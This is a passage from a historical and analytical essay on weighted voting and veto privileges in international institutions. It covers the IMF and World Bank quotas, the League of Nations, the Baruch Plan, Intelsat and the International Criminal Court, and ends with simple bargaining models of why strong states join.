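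Most other delegations also wanted larger quotas, and not only for prestige. Knorr explains that a member could draw foreign currency worth up to 25% of its quota each year, until the Fund held twice the quota in that member's own currency. Membership also cost little in gold. *After the Gold Standard, 1931-1999*, a collection of monetary documents, reprints the rule that each member paid in gold the smaller of 25% of its quota or 10% of its official gold and dollar holdings. A country with a quota of $100 million and $50 million in such holdings paid $5 million in gold and the rest in its own currency. In return, it could draw up to $25 million a year and received 1,000 votes on top of the equal number that every member got.

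On these terms, almost any country that expected to borrow had reason to ask for a larger quota. The Cato Institute's *Bretton Woods Transcripts Discovered* reports that many of the poorer countries sought larger quotas and smaller gold payments, and that Egypt proposed giving regions such as the Middle East their own executive directors. The conference voted down all of these proposals. France resented its place behind China. Several delegations recorded reservations about the agreements, and the Department of State's *United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference* includes these reservations alongside the texts.

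The organisers met some of the demand for larger quotas by enlarging the total. Before the conference, British and American experts had planned for about $8 billion among the Allies, and the final quotas came to $8.8 billion. A quota can rise by $50 million, but a state either has a veto or does not, so this method could not have settled the argument over the Security Council. A delegation's extra votes mattered less than they seemed to, however, because every other member's increase reduced its share.

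At the World Bank, by contrast, poorer countries tried to keep their subscriptions small, because a member's subscription determined its votes and its liability but not how much it could borrow. In Knorr's figures, Ethiopia had a Fund quota of $6 million and a Bank subscription of $3 million, while Panama's were $500,000 and $200,000. The United States took on $425 million more at the Bank than at the Fund. The Soviet delegation also held out for a smaller subscription of $900 million, and accepted $1.2 billion only on the last day. If countries had mainly wanted votes, they would have competed for Bank subscriptions as well.

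### Basic votes

Basing votes only on financial contributions would have left the smallest countries with almost none. Each IMF member received 250 basic votes, plus one vote for each $100,000 of its quota. Woodward (2007), in *IMF Voting Reform*, a paper for a group of developing countries, describes this as a "rather unequal" compromise between delegations that wanted one vote for each member and delegations that wanted votes to follow economic size. The Bank used the same rule, with subscriptions in place of quotas.

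Panama's quota of $500,000 gave it 5 votes, and its 250 basic votes raised the total to 255. The United States had 27,500 votes from its quota and 27,750 in all. Basic votes cut the ratio of American to Panamanian votes from 5,500:1 to about 109:1.

Basic votes had much less effect on the overall balance. According to the IMF's *Quota Distribution* (2003), the 45 countries in the original calculation had 99,390 votes, of which 11,250, or 11.3%, were basic votes. Buira's figure of 12.4% leaves out the Soviet Union, which never joined, and Denmark, whose quota the conference did not set. The United States had about 31% of the quotas and 28% of the votes. Buira counts fourteen countries with quotas of $10 million or less. They made up almost a third of the members but together had at most 4,900 votes, about 5% of the total.

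Buira calls basic votes a "symbolic recognition" that states are legally equal, and the vote totals support that description. The compromise gave small states a visible presence without letting them outvote the large contributors. It also fixed the number of basic votes rather than their share of the total, so any increase in quotas would reduce that share.

### Why votes followed money

Knorr gave the usual justification in 1948, that countries differed so widely in the help they would give or receive that giving each one vote made no sense. A creditor with the same vote as a borrower could find its money lent out on terms it opposed. Linking votes to quotas gave each country influence roughly in line with what it put at risk.

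The original Articles of the IMF took this further for some decisions about access to the Fund's money, such as waiving the normal limits on drawing. In these votes, a member gained one vote for every $400,000 in net sales of its currency by the Fund to other members, and lost one for every $400,000 in its own net drawings. If other members had drawn a net $1 billion in American currency, the United States would have gained 2,500 votes. A country with net drawings of $40 million would have lost 100.

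The link between contributions and votes was weaker than it looked, because most members paid mainly in currencies that few others wanted. Contributions of the same official value added the same number of votes whether they were paid in francs or dollars, but after the war most countries needed dollars. In the Fund's first years, much of Europe expected to borrow, and the United States, the main source of usable money, had less than a third of the votes. This is hard to reconcile with the IMF's 2003 statement that creditor countries had always held a clear majority of quotas.

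Votes based on quotas were nevertheless easier to defend than a veto for named states. At San Francisco the great powers had to explain why France should have a privilege that Brazil lacked, and could appeal only to their role in keeping the peace. At Bretton Woods the Americans could point to income, trade and gold, and to the larger payment that came with a larger vote. Delegates who disliked their quotas argued more for a higher rank than against the ranking itself. In his seminar, Mikesell concealed the calculation that would have shown the quotas were not neutral, which suggests that the Americans valued the appearance of neutrality.

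A larger American quota also benefited other countries, which wanted access to dollars, because it put more dollars in the pool. The Security Council veto gave other members no such direct benefit beyond the great powers' participation.

### How special majorities protected the United States

The United States had 28% of the votes, so it could veto only decisions that required a special majority. According to Buira, the proposal at Bretton Woods was to require special majorities for only two kinds of decision, but the Articles required them for nine.

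The original four-fifths threshold applied to amendments as well as to changes in quotas. The United States could block either on its own, because all the other countries together would have had only 72% of the votes. Britain, with 13%, could not, but Britain and the Soviet Union together could have, with nearly 26%.

The United States had a much larger share of the votes than it needed to veto changes to the system. If all other quotas had stayed the same, an American quota of about $1.8 billion would still have given it just over a fifth of the votes, which was enough. The remaining $950 million or so added no veto power, but it gave the United States more influence over ordinary decisions and the Fund more dollars. A desire to give Washington this veto therefore would not explain the full size of its quota.

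One rule in the Articles also came close to giving particular states a veto by name. A majority of the votes could change the official gold value of all members' currencies together, but every member with at least 10% of the quotas had to approve. Only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had quotas that large. The rule did not name them, but it gave a veto over the price of gold to the three states that historians consider most likely to have needed one in the UN.

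The United States also gained the Fund's headquarters, because the Articles placed the principal office in the territory of the member with the largest quota.

The United States would have had about 31% of the Bank's votes if every country at the conference had joined. Without the Soviet Union, it had about 34%. (Knorr's article prints 24.23%, which does not fit his figures for subscriptions or for the British and Chinese shares.) Either 31% or 34% was enough to block a capital increase, a power the United States has since lost.

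### What Congress required

The United States could not use any of these special majorities to block an ordinary drawing from the Fund. Senator Robert Taft, the leading opponent of the agreements, complained that Americans would supply the valuable money while borrowers controlled the board. Many bankers also disliked the Fund, though they were friendlier to the Bank.

Congress approved American membership of both institutions in the Bretton Woods Agreements Act, which President Truman signed on 31 July 1945. The Act required Congress to pass a law before anyone could agree on behalf of the United States to change the American quota or the gold value of the dollar, buy more shares in the Bank, accept an amendment to either treaty, or lend to either institution. Because the United States had a veto over amendments, Congress could in practice block them by not passing such a law.

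The Act also created a council of senior officials, chaired by the treasury secretary, to coordinate policy and guide the American representatives. Congress told those representatives to ask the Fund for a formal ruling on whether it could lend for anything beyond short-term currency stabilisation. If the Fund ruled that it could, they were to propose an amendment forbidding such loans. The Fund's directors ruled in September 1946 that its money was for temporary help with payments deficits. Congress also wanted assurance that the Bank, unlike the Fund, could make long-term loans to stabilise currencies and rebuild monetary systems.

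These conditions suggest that Congress worried more about how the Fund would use American money than about a particular share of the votes. The Act set no minimum share and no minimum threshold for special majorities, perhaps because the Articles already contained both. Congress dealt with the remaining risk by limiting what the Fund could do and what American officials could agree to. Other countries gave up less this way than they would have with a larger American vote.

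In the final votes, the House approved the bill by 345 to 18 and the Senate by 61 to 16, as the Bretton Woods Committee records. Because the United States joined by ordinary statute and not by treaty, the bill needed only 39 of the 77 Senate votes cast, and it would still have passed if 22 supporters had switched sides. As with the UN Charter, nobody knows how many would have opposed a version that gave the United States a weaker position. The United States deposited its acceptance on 20 December 1945, and the Articles of the IMF came into force a week later.

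### The Soviet refusal

The Soviet Union never ratified the Bretton Woods agreements. It would have had 12,250 votes in the Fund, about 12% of the total, along with the right to appoint its own director and a veto over general changes in the price of gold. The Americans had also accepted a clause that let a member change its currency's official value without the Fund's approval if the change did not affect other members' international transactions. This suited the Soviet Union, whose government controlled all its foreign trade.

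At the end of December 1945, the Soviet government told the US government that it needed to study the agreements further in light of postwar economic conditions. It sent observers to the governors' first meeting, in Savannah, Georgia, in March 1946, but did not join. In 1947 a Soviet delegate at the UN called the two institutions "branches of Wall Street".

The public explanations do not reliably explain the decision, but the terms of membership suggest several likely reasons. Members had to report their gold holdings, gold production, trade and national income, much of which the Soviet government treated as secret. They also had to leave part of their gold with an institution based in the United States. A country could not avoid these obligations by joining only the Bank, because the Bank admitted only members of the Fund.

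The benefits to the Soviet Union were small by comparison. Knorr observed that open trade among many countries suited the American economic system, and stable, convertible currencies mattered little to a state with few imports and exports. The Soviet Union did want money for reconstruction, and in January 1945 it had asked the United States for a $6 billion loan, which it never received. Its Fund quota would have let it draw at most $300 million a year, officially for temporary balance-of-payments problems.

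Britain accepted the Bretton Woods agreements in the same month that it signed for an American loan of $3.75 billion, and Washington treated the two as a package. Britain had slightly more votes than the Soviet Union was offered, but the loan probably had more to do with its decision to join. Poland and Czechoslovakia, which badly needed help with reconstruction, joined with only about 1.5% of the votes each, while the Soviet Union stayed out despite being offered eight times that share.

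Extra votes could make membership more attractive only to a state that cared about what the votes decided. They could do little for a state that had little interest in borrowing or in shaping the rules of world trade, and that objected to the obligations of membership. The Americans raised the Soviet share of the votes, but the obstacle to meeting the participation constraint was more likely the low value of membership itself.

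The Soviet Union refused to join, but a different voting privilege might have changed its decision. It was offered many votes, but not enough to block a quota change or an amendment alone, or to stop the Fund from refusing it money. It did join the UN, where it received a veto over enforcement. A comparable veto at the Fund might have reassured Stalin, but it would not have supplied the reconstruction loan or kept the gold figures secret. Soviet delegates had bargained hard over their quota in 1944, which suggests that their government was then seriously considering membership. Over the next eighteen months, the number of votes on offer did not change, but the war ended, relations with Washington worsened and the loan did not come.

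The refusal could not block the Fund, because its Articles came into force once governments with 65% of the quotas had accepted them, and countries other than the Soviet Union had more than 86%. The UN Charter, by contrast, could not take effect until the Soviet Union ratified it, which gave Stalin far more leverage over its voting rules. Without the Soviet Union, the American share of the Fund's votes rose to about 32%, and India, with the sixth-largest quota, took the last of the five board seats reserved for the largest members.

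## Comparisons with other institutions

The Soviet Union stayed out of the IMF although the founders had offered it about 12% of the votes, so a generous privilege does not always persuade a strong state to join. The League of Nations, the Baruch Plan for atomic energy, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the International Criminal Court also provide evidence that special privileges are neither sufficient nor necessary for strong states to join, although each case has other explanations too.

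### The League of Nations

The League of Nations, which began work in 1920, offered the great powers nearly the same position as the UN did in 1945. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan were to have permanent seats on its Council, alongside four elected members. Most decisions in both the Council and the Assembly required unanimity. James counts as many as 15 vetoes in the Council and 58 in the Assembly, and notes that the unanimity rule was partly an attempt to forestall opposition in the US Senate.

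The veto that the United States would have had in the League of Nations Council failed to win over the Senate because senators objected mainly to Article X of the Covenant, under which members promised to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" each other's territory and independence. The Council's only role under this article was to advise members on how to fulfil the promise. If one member invaded another, the duty to defend the victim would arise immediately. An American veto could have stopped the Council from giving advice, but it could not have cancelled the duty. Article XVI similarly required members, without waiting for a vote, to cut off trade with any state that went to war in breach of the Covenant.

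President Woodrow Wilson tried to reassure the Senate by pointing to the veto. He told its foreign relations committee in August 1919 that the League Council could not give advice without an American vote, unless the United States was a party to the dispute. He also said that the duty in Article X was moral, not legal. Henry Cabot Lodge, the committee's Republican chairman, warned that the article would take away Congress's exclusive power to declare war.

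Lodge proposed a reservation under which the United States would have no obligation under Article X unless Congress agreed in the particular case. James notes that 35 of the 49 Republican senators were ready to accept the Covenant with a statement protecting Congress's powers. Wilson urged Democrats to reject any such version, and in November 1919 the treaty with reservations failed by 39 votes to 55. The treaty without reservations also failed, by 38 votes to 53. In a second vote in March 1920, a version with reservations received 49 votes to 35, seven short of the necessary two-thirds.

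The United States might therefore have joined if it had been released from a duty, without any extra voting privilege. Other members might well have agreed. Viscount Grey, a former British foreign secretary who had just returned from a mission to Washington, wrote publicly in January 1920 that American membership with reservations was better than none. The concession would also have changed little in practice, since James describes Article X as virtually a dead letter, and no government went to war because of it.

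A veto protects a state only from what an institution decides by voting. Article X, the duty in the League Covenant that most alarmed American senators, was part of the treaty itself, so the League's history does not show that they were indifferent to vetoes. The UN Charter has no equivalent of Article X. Members must carry out the Security Council's decisions, but they have to supply troops only under special agreements that they negotiate and ratify themselves. Because the Charter's main duties depend on a vote, a veto gave the United States much more protection in 1945 than it would have in 1920.

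Brazil left the League of Nations because it did not get a permanent seat on the Council. It had held an elected seat since 1920, which gave it a veto, and in March 1926 it used that veto to stop Germany from entering with a permanent seat. Spain and Poland also wanted permanent seats. The League offered all three a smaller concession, a new kind of elected seat whose holder could stand for re-election. Poland accepted. Spain gave notice of withdrawal but changed its mind before the two-year notice period ended, while Brazil gave notice in June 1926 and never returned. Germany took its permanent seat that September.

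The same offer satisfied Poland at once and Spain after a delay, but Brazil left. Poland had no Council seat during the dispute, while Brazil and Spain could already block decisions, so those two were arguing over their rank and how secure their seats were. Brazil was far from the European disputes that took up most of the Council's time, so it had less to lose by leaving.

Permanent Council seats did not keep most of their holders in the League of Nations. Of the seven states that held or were assigned one, only Britain and France stayed to the end. The United States never took up its seat; Japan, Germany and Italy withdrew; and the League expelled the Soviet Union.

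Japan left the League of Nations over a decision it could not veto. In October 1931 it cast the only vote against a Council resolution calling on it to withdraw its troops in Manchuria, which blocked the resolution. China later took the dispute to the Assembly under Article XV, which disregarded the votes of the parties and so in effect applied obligatory abstention to a great power. In February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report against Japan by 42 votes to 1, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal a month later. However, Japan had already decided to keep Manchuria, and a veto over the report would have left the dispute unsettled.

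### The Baruch Plan

Less than eight months after the UN Charter came into force, the United States proposed lifting the veto on matters of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

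Baruch argued that there would be too little time for debate. A state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. If it also held a veto, it could block every response during that time.

Baruch added this part of the plan himself. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, had drafted the original version without any provision for punishment. Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that the consultants saw their scheme as a warning device. If a government drove out the inspectors and seized a plant, it would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, and the other members could go to war in the meantime. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups both unanimously opposed Baruch's proposal for formal penalties, but Truman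 sided with Baruch.

Wu notes that in 1945 the American administration insisted on a veto over any use of American forces. A year later, Baruch's plan would have let a majority of the Council punish an atomic violation against the wishes of any permanent member, including the United States. Baruch briefed the Senate's atomic energy committee two days before his speech, and its members seemed to welcome the idea.

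Their reaction casts some doubt on Truman's later claim that no arrangement without a veto could have passed the Senate. But the senators were responding to a proposal and never had to vote on a treaty. They also had little reason to fear that the United States would be outvoted. Wu finds that American officials expected violations to come from the Soviet Union or its allies, and most of the Council's members were friendly to Washington. A Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation predicted that any controlling organisation would in reality be American (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

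Gromyko, by now the Soviet representative at the UN, replied to Baruch on 19 June with a rival plan. States would ban atomic weapons by treaty and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would apply to any Security Council action on them. In July he said that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members.

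The Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a cable sent that day by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Gromyko's main objections were that the report did not place atomic control within the Security Council's system, that its proposals on the veto amounted to revising the Charter, and that it did not put a ban on atomic weapons first. The result also showed why the veto mattered to Moscow, since without it the Soviet Union could count only on its own vote and Poland's.

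No state had a veto in the Commission, so the two abstentions could not stop the report. It went to the Security Council, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out that the Soviet Union did have a veto there. Even without one, the Soviet government could have defeated the plan by refusing to sign the treaty, because a system of atomic control that left out the second-strongest state would have been of little use.

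### Other reasons for the Soviet refusal

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it. The order of the steps was among the most important. Baruch wanted a survey of the world's uranium and thorium near the start, which would have exposed Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only once the whole system was working. Washington could have collected the information and then stopped, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a "hidden U.S. veto" over the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to show both immediately.

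When the Security Council took up the Commission's report in February 1947, Gromyko began by calling the proposals one-sided and an attempt to preserve a monopoly, and by protesting that they put off a ban on atomic weapons indefinitely (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947). OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, also gives the lack of a ban as the official Soviet reason for abstaining, but adds that Moscow was unwilling to give up its veto.

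Stalin also wanted his own bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. Hindsight may have influenced this judgement, but the programme supports it.

Several Americans thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless. Wallace argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories would be free to respond however they chose, including by war if necessary. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued similarly that a veto in the Council would not restrain anyone once cooperation had collapsed. The American delegation itself pointed out that victims of an atomic attack could act in self-defence under Article 51 without a vote. It suggested widening the meaning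 of "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for one. That could have met much of Baruch's concern about delay without changing the veto.

The two sides moved closer on voting. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's system. By July 1947 the Commission's delegates had agreed that no veto should apply to the control agency's daily work, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported, though the Soviet Union still wanted one over punishment. Stalin had accepted much the same division at Yalta, where he kept his veto only over enforcement. Wu suggests that the United States, by being rigid, may have missed a chance to bargain, or at least to make Moscow explain what inspections it would allow.

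Even so, the narrower gap did not lead to an agreement, and a plan that left the veto alone would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe list five changes that might have rescued international control, none of which involves the voting rule. They include equal military power, fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia, and a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that the American administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. They have much better sources for the American side than for the Soviet one, so their account of Soviet motives is less certain.

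### Intelsat

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. In the 1960s the United States accepted a voting privilege in Intelsat, knowing that the privilege would be temporary. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces how the organisation's voting rules changed and proposes it as a model for an international AI project.

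The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat, the international satellite communications system, in 1964. Members contributed capital and received votes in proportion to their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States was the largest user, and the estimate included its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Like the IMF's quota formula, this method gave a technical justification for a ranking that suited the strongest member.

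| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 60.1% at first, with a floor of 50.5% | No more than 40%, whatever its use of the system |
| Ordinary decisions | The United States could pass them alone | The United States needed other members |
| Important decisions | The American votes plus 12.5% from other members | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all the governors but three |
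| Management | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed, after a set procedure |

The floor existed because members who joined later could receive no more than 17% of the votes between them, and everyone else's share shrank in proportion. (Forethought's two figures do not quite fit together, because a 17% cut would take 60.1% down to 49.9%. A starting share of 61%, the figure usually given elsewhere, leads to 50.6%.)

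Under the interim terms, the United States had a majority of the votes, which no state has at the IMF or the World Bank, but decisions on fourteen important matters also needed 12.5% of the vote from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least four percentage points had to come from Europe. For budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. The United States and those three countries could then carry a decision without European votes. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

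The definitive terms ended both the American majority and the American veto. With 40% of the votes, the United States could still keep the other members from reaching two-thirds. But a proposal could also pass if all but three governors supported it, however many votes those three had, so the United States needed three allies on the board to be sure of blocking it.

The Americans accepted these terms partly because they had promised in 1964 to renegotiate. The promise was mainly a concession to the Europeans, who lacked the technology to build a rival system but expected to catch up and bargain from a stronger position later. American negotiators expected this too, so they tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

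American officials cared most about the early decisions. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, had planned a network of medium-altitude satellites that would mainly have served rich countries. The US government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations, so that the system could reach poor countries before Soviet influence did. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969. By the time the United States lost its majority, it had achieved most of what it wanted the majority for.

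The United States had a strong outside option, since it had the technology and COMSAT had raised $200 million from investors. It still needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies, and a system imposed by Washington would have been poor propaganda. It committed to a multilateral system in 1962, before consulting anyone about the terms. This suggests its participation did not depend on getting 60% of the votes, although it might have backed out if its partners had insisted on equal votes. Its negotiators kept the talks away from the UN partly to avoid that demand.

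By 1973, Intelsat's satellites were in orbit and American companies were using them, so leaving would have been expensive. The United States might have refused a 40% cap when it joined in 1964 and still accepted one in 1973. A temporary privilege can therefore persuade a powerful state to join when it has least reason to, then end once membership has become valuable for other reasons. In 1944, the State Department's drafters similarly suggested accepting a full veto for a limited time. Intelsat required renegotiation from the beginning, whereas the UN Charter lets each permanent member block any change to its own veto.

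The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. Most of its long-distance traffic was domestic, so it had little use for a worldwide system. Intersputnik, the rival organisation it set up in 1971, remained small.

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, gives no member a veto. Each member has one vote in the assembly that elects the judges and the prosecutor. The prosecutor can open an investigation without a request from any government, if the judges agree.

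The permanent members of the Security Council could have had much more control over the International Criminal Court. A draft that UN legal experts completed in 1994 required the Council's consent to prosecute any case arising from a situation it was dealing with as a threat to peace. A single permanent member could have blocked such a case by vetoing consent. Singapore proposed the reverse, that a case should go ahead unless the Council voted to suspend it. Britain accepted this before the 1998 Rome conference, and Article 16 of the Rome Statute now allows the Council to suspend a case for a year at a time. A permanent member that wants to protect someone has to win a Council vote, which any of the other four can veto.

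The Rome conference adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States and China voted against. Russia voted in favour and signed in 2000, but it never ratified the statute and withdrew its signature in 2016. President Clinton signed for the United States on the last possible day but advised against sending the treaty to the Senate. The Bush administration renounced the signature in 2002.

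France and Britain, which both hold a veto in the Security Council, joined the International Criminal Court, where they have none, even though both often send troops abroad. They had less to fear than the United States because the court acts only when a country's own courts are unwilling or unable to, and both trusted their courts to meet that standard. France had also obtained a smaller concession, an article that let a new member exempt its nationals and territory from the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. France used the article when it ratified in 2000 and gave up the exemption early, in 2008. Britain did not use it.

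American officials' main objection was that the International Criminal Court could try citizens of a state that had not joined if the alleged crime took place on a member's territory. Staying out therefore did not fully protect Americans from prosecution. This made staying out less attractive, but the United States still did not join. Before the Rome conference, Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the foreign relations committee, had warned that the Senate would reject any treaty without a clear American veto. His demand may have been sincere, but he opposed the court in almost any form, so a veto might not have won his vote.

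The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court needed ratification by any 60 states, and it came into force in July 2002 without the three strongest military powers. More than 120 states have since joined, and Japan and Germany became the largest contributors to the budget. The court has convicted militia leaders and commanders from several African countries. In March 2025 the Philippines, which had left the court in 2019, handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, over crimes allegedly committed while the country was still a member.

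The International Criminal Court has no police and relies on governments to make arrests, so it has had much less success against people whom strong states protect. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023, but Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited in September 2024. The United States has imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutors and judges over investigations into American or Israeli conduct.

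Powerful states that have not joined the International Criminal Court can still use it through the Security Council, which may refer situations in non-member countries to the court. The Council referred Darfur in 2005, with the United States and China abstaining, and unanimously referred Libya in 2011. Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014. These states have a say in some of the court's work without accepting its jurisdiction over themselves, which makes membership less attractive to them.

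The founders chose a court with equal rules over one that might have had more powerful members. The court needs cooperation in particular places to make arrests and gather evidence, and weaker governments can often supply it. A body that had to restrain the great powers, as the authority Baruch proposed would have, could not begin without them as members.

### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

These cases are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a representative sample. The League and the Baruch Plan are famous because they failed, and Forethought chose Intelsat because it looked worth copying. Strong states have also joined many bodies in which every member has one vote, including the Universal Postal Union and the World Health Organization. Arguments about the veto seldom mention these bodies, which makes privilege look more necessary than it is. The sample may also be biased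 in the other direction, because plans leave few records when governments drop them early over great powers' refusal to accept equal votes.

The institutions also differ in much more than their voting rules. Atomic energy offers a fairly close comparison, because the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the International Atomic Energy Agency when it began work in 1957, and neither had a veto there. But the agency promoted civilian nuclear power and had no right to inspect either country's weapons plants. By then, Stalin was dead and the Soviet Union had its own bombs. Any of these differences could explain why the Soviet Union joined one atomic body after refusing another.

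Zaidi and Dafoe treat the atomic episode as a single observation because one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend studying how officials reacted at each step instead of relying on the outcome. By that standard, the League provides the best evidence of the four. Senators voted on the same treaty with and without reservations, so the record shows which change won support. There was no such vote on a UN Charter without a veto or a criminal court with one.

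| Case | Formal privilege | Who joined | Who stayed out or left | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | A veto for every Council member and permanent seats for the great powers | Britain, France, Italy and Japan at the start, Germany in 1926, the Soviet Union in 1934 | The United States never joined. Brazil, Japan, Germany and Italy left, and the League expelled the Soviet Union | The United States objected to the automatic duty in Article X. Japan, Germany and Italy wanted territory or arms that the League's rules denied them |
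| Baruch Plan | No veto over the punishment of atomic violations, but American control over the pace of disarmament | Nobody, because the plan never became a treaty | The Soviet Union refused | Stalin wanted his own bomb and would not admit inspectors |
| Intelsat | An American majority until 1973, then a 40% cap | The United States, its main allies and later many developing countries | The Soviet Union stayed out and set up Intersputnik | The United States led in technology and wanted a Cold War success. By 1973, leaving would have been costly |
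| International Criminal Court | None inside the court, though the Security Council can refer or suspend cases | More than 120 states, including Britain and France | The United States, Russia and China stayed out | The three feared prosecution of their own soldiers and officials |

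## Bargaining models and measures of voting power

Suppose a strong state is considering whether to join a new institution. In 70% of cases the institution will act as the state wishes, and the state will gain 10. In the other 30% the other members will outvote it, and it will lose 20. Staying out is worth 3. Without a veto, membership is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, so the state stays out. A full veto removes the losses and makes membership worth 7. A veto that covers half of the cases in which the state would be outvoted makes membership worth 4, which is enough for the state to join.

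If the veto covers a share s of the dangerous cases, membership is worth 1 + 6s. A state with an outside option of 3 therefore needs a veto over a third of them. If its outside option rises to 5, it needs a veto over two-thirds, and a veto over half, which was enough before, no longer is. If its outside option exceeds 7, even a veto over all of them is not enough.

The smallest sufficient concession thus depends on the state's outside option, which the state knows best and has reason to exaggerate. If it persuades the founders that its outside option is 5 when it is 3, it gets a veto twice as broad as it needs. If the founders think 3 and 5 equally likely, they have an even chance of losing the state if they offer one-third, and an even chance of conceding more than necessary if they offer two-thirds.

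Tough demands can also prevent a good agreement. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, model negotiators who declare that they will reject any offer below some threshold, and whose declarations bind them with some probability. When everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning alone) that wastes some of the possible gains. Equilibria that waste none of them exist only if the declarations are likely enough to bind and the negotiators are few enough. The five powers at San Francisco were in a similar position, since the Charter needed all of them. However, Stalin's two retreats suggest that their declarations did not bind them tightly.

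It also matters which cases the veto covers. Suppose the state would lose 35 in each of half the dangerous cases and only 5 in each of the others, so that the average loss is still 20. A veto over the high-loss half makes membership worth 6.25, almost as much as a full veto does. A veto over the low-loss half makes it worth only 1.75, and the state stays out. If the great powers feared enforcement far more than mediation, as James's archival argument for a narrower veto implies, a veto over enforcement alone would have given them most of what they wanted.

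A right to stand aside could work too. If it cut the state's loss from 20 to 10 whenever the others outvoted it, membership would be worth 4, the same as with the half veto, and the others could still act. One option in Hull's 1943 memorandum was close to this.

Other states' vetoes make membership less attractive. If a rival's veto blocked 20 of every 70 decisions that the state wanted, membership with a full veto would be worth 5 instead of 7.

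### Acting outside the Council

The example treats joining and acting alone as alternatives, but a superpower can hold a seat on the Security Council and still act alone when the Council refuses. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten, 2001) uses a game-theoretic model to study how this option changes bargaining between states with vetoes and conflicting interests.

Suppose outcomes in a crisis range from 0, no intervention, to 10, the strong intervention that a superpower wants. Another veto holder wants 0. If the superpower cannot act outside the Council, the other state vetoes any intervention and the outcome is 0. Now suppose the superpower can carry out the full intervention alone, but the extra burden is as bad for it as losing 3 points on the scale. Both states then prefer any agreement between 7 and 10 to unilateral action, because the superpower avoids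 the extra burden and the other state gets a milder intervention.

Voeten finds that a superpower that can act outside the Council, alone or with an ally, can reach agreements that others would otherwise veto, though usually not on the terms it likes best. This depends largely on whether its threat to act alone is credible. If acting alone carried a penalty of 12 points, the superpower would prefer no intervention, so its threat would be a bluff. The other state may not know whether the penalty is 3 or 12. If it wrongly suspects a bluff and vetoes, the superpower acts alone, which is worse for both than a compromise at 8. If it believes a bluff, the Council authorises an intervention that the superpower would not have started alone.

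Voeten applies the model to the Council in the 1990s, including the failure to agree on intervention in Kosovo. The model also bears on 1945, because a state that can still act alone after joining gives up less by joining. Its participation constraint is therefore easier to meet than it would be if membership meant giving up the outside option. The United States could join the UN without losing the ability to fight alongside Britain, as Connally reminded the other delegates. A veto held by a weaker state restrains a superpower only to the extent that acting without the Council has drawbacks for the superpower. But the model assumes that vetoes already exist, so it cannot show whether the founders needed to grant them.

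### Rules that members will obey

Most international institutions cannot force an outvoted government to comply. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2006) ask which voting rule works best under that condition. In their model, a joint action succeeds only if every member takes part. Members choose the rule without knowing which side they will be on in future votes, so they all want the same one.

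Take three states, each with an even chance of favouring any proposal. If the action goes ahead, each supporter gains 6 and each opponent loses 8. With two supporters and one opponent, the three together gain 4, so the best rule is a majority of two, provided that someone can enforce it. In general, an action is worthwhile if the share of members in favour is at least

loss ÷ (gain + loss)

which here is 8/14, or about 57%. Under majority rule, the states adopt half of all proposals and each gains 1.25 per meeting on average. Under unanimity, they adopt only one proposal in eight and each gains 0.75.

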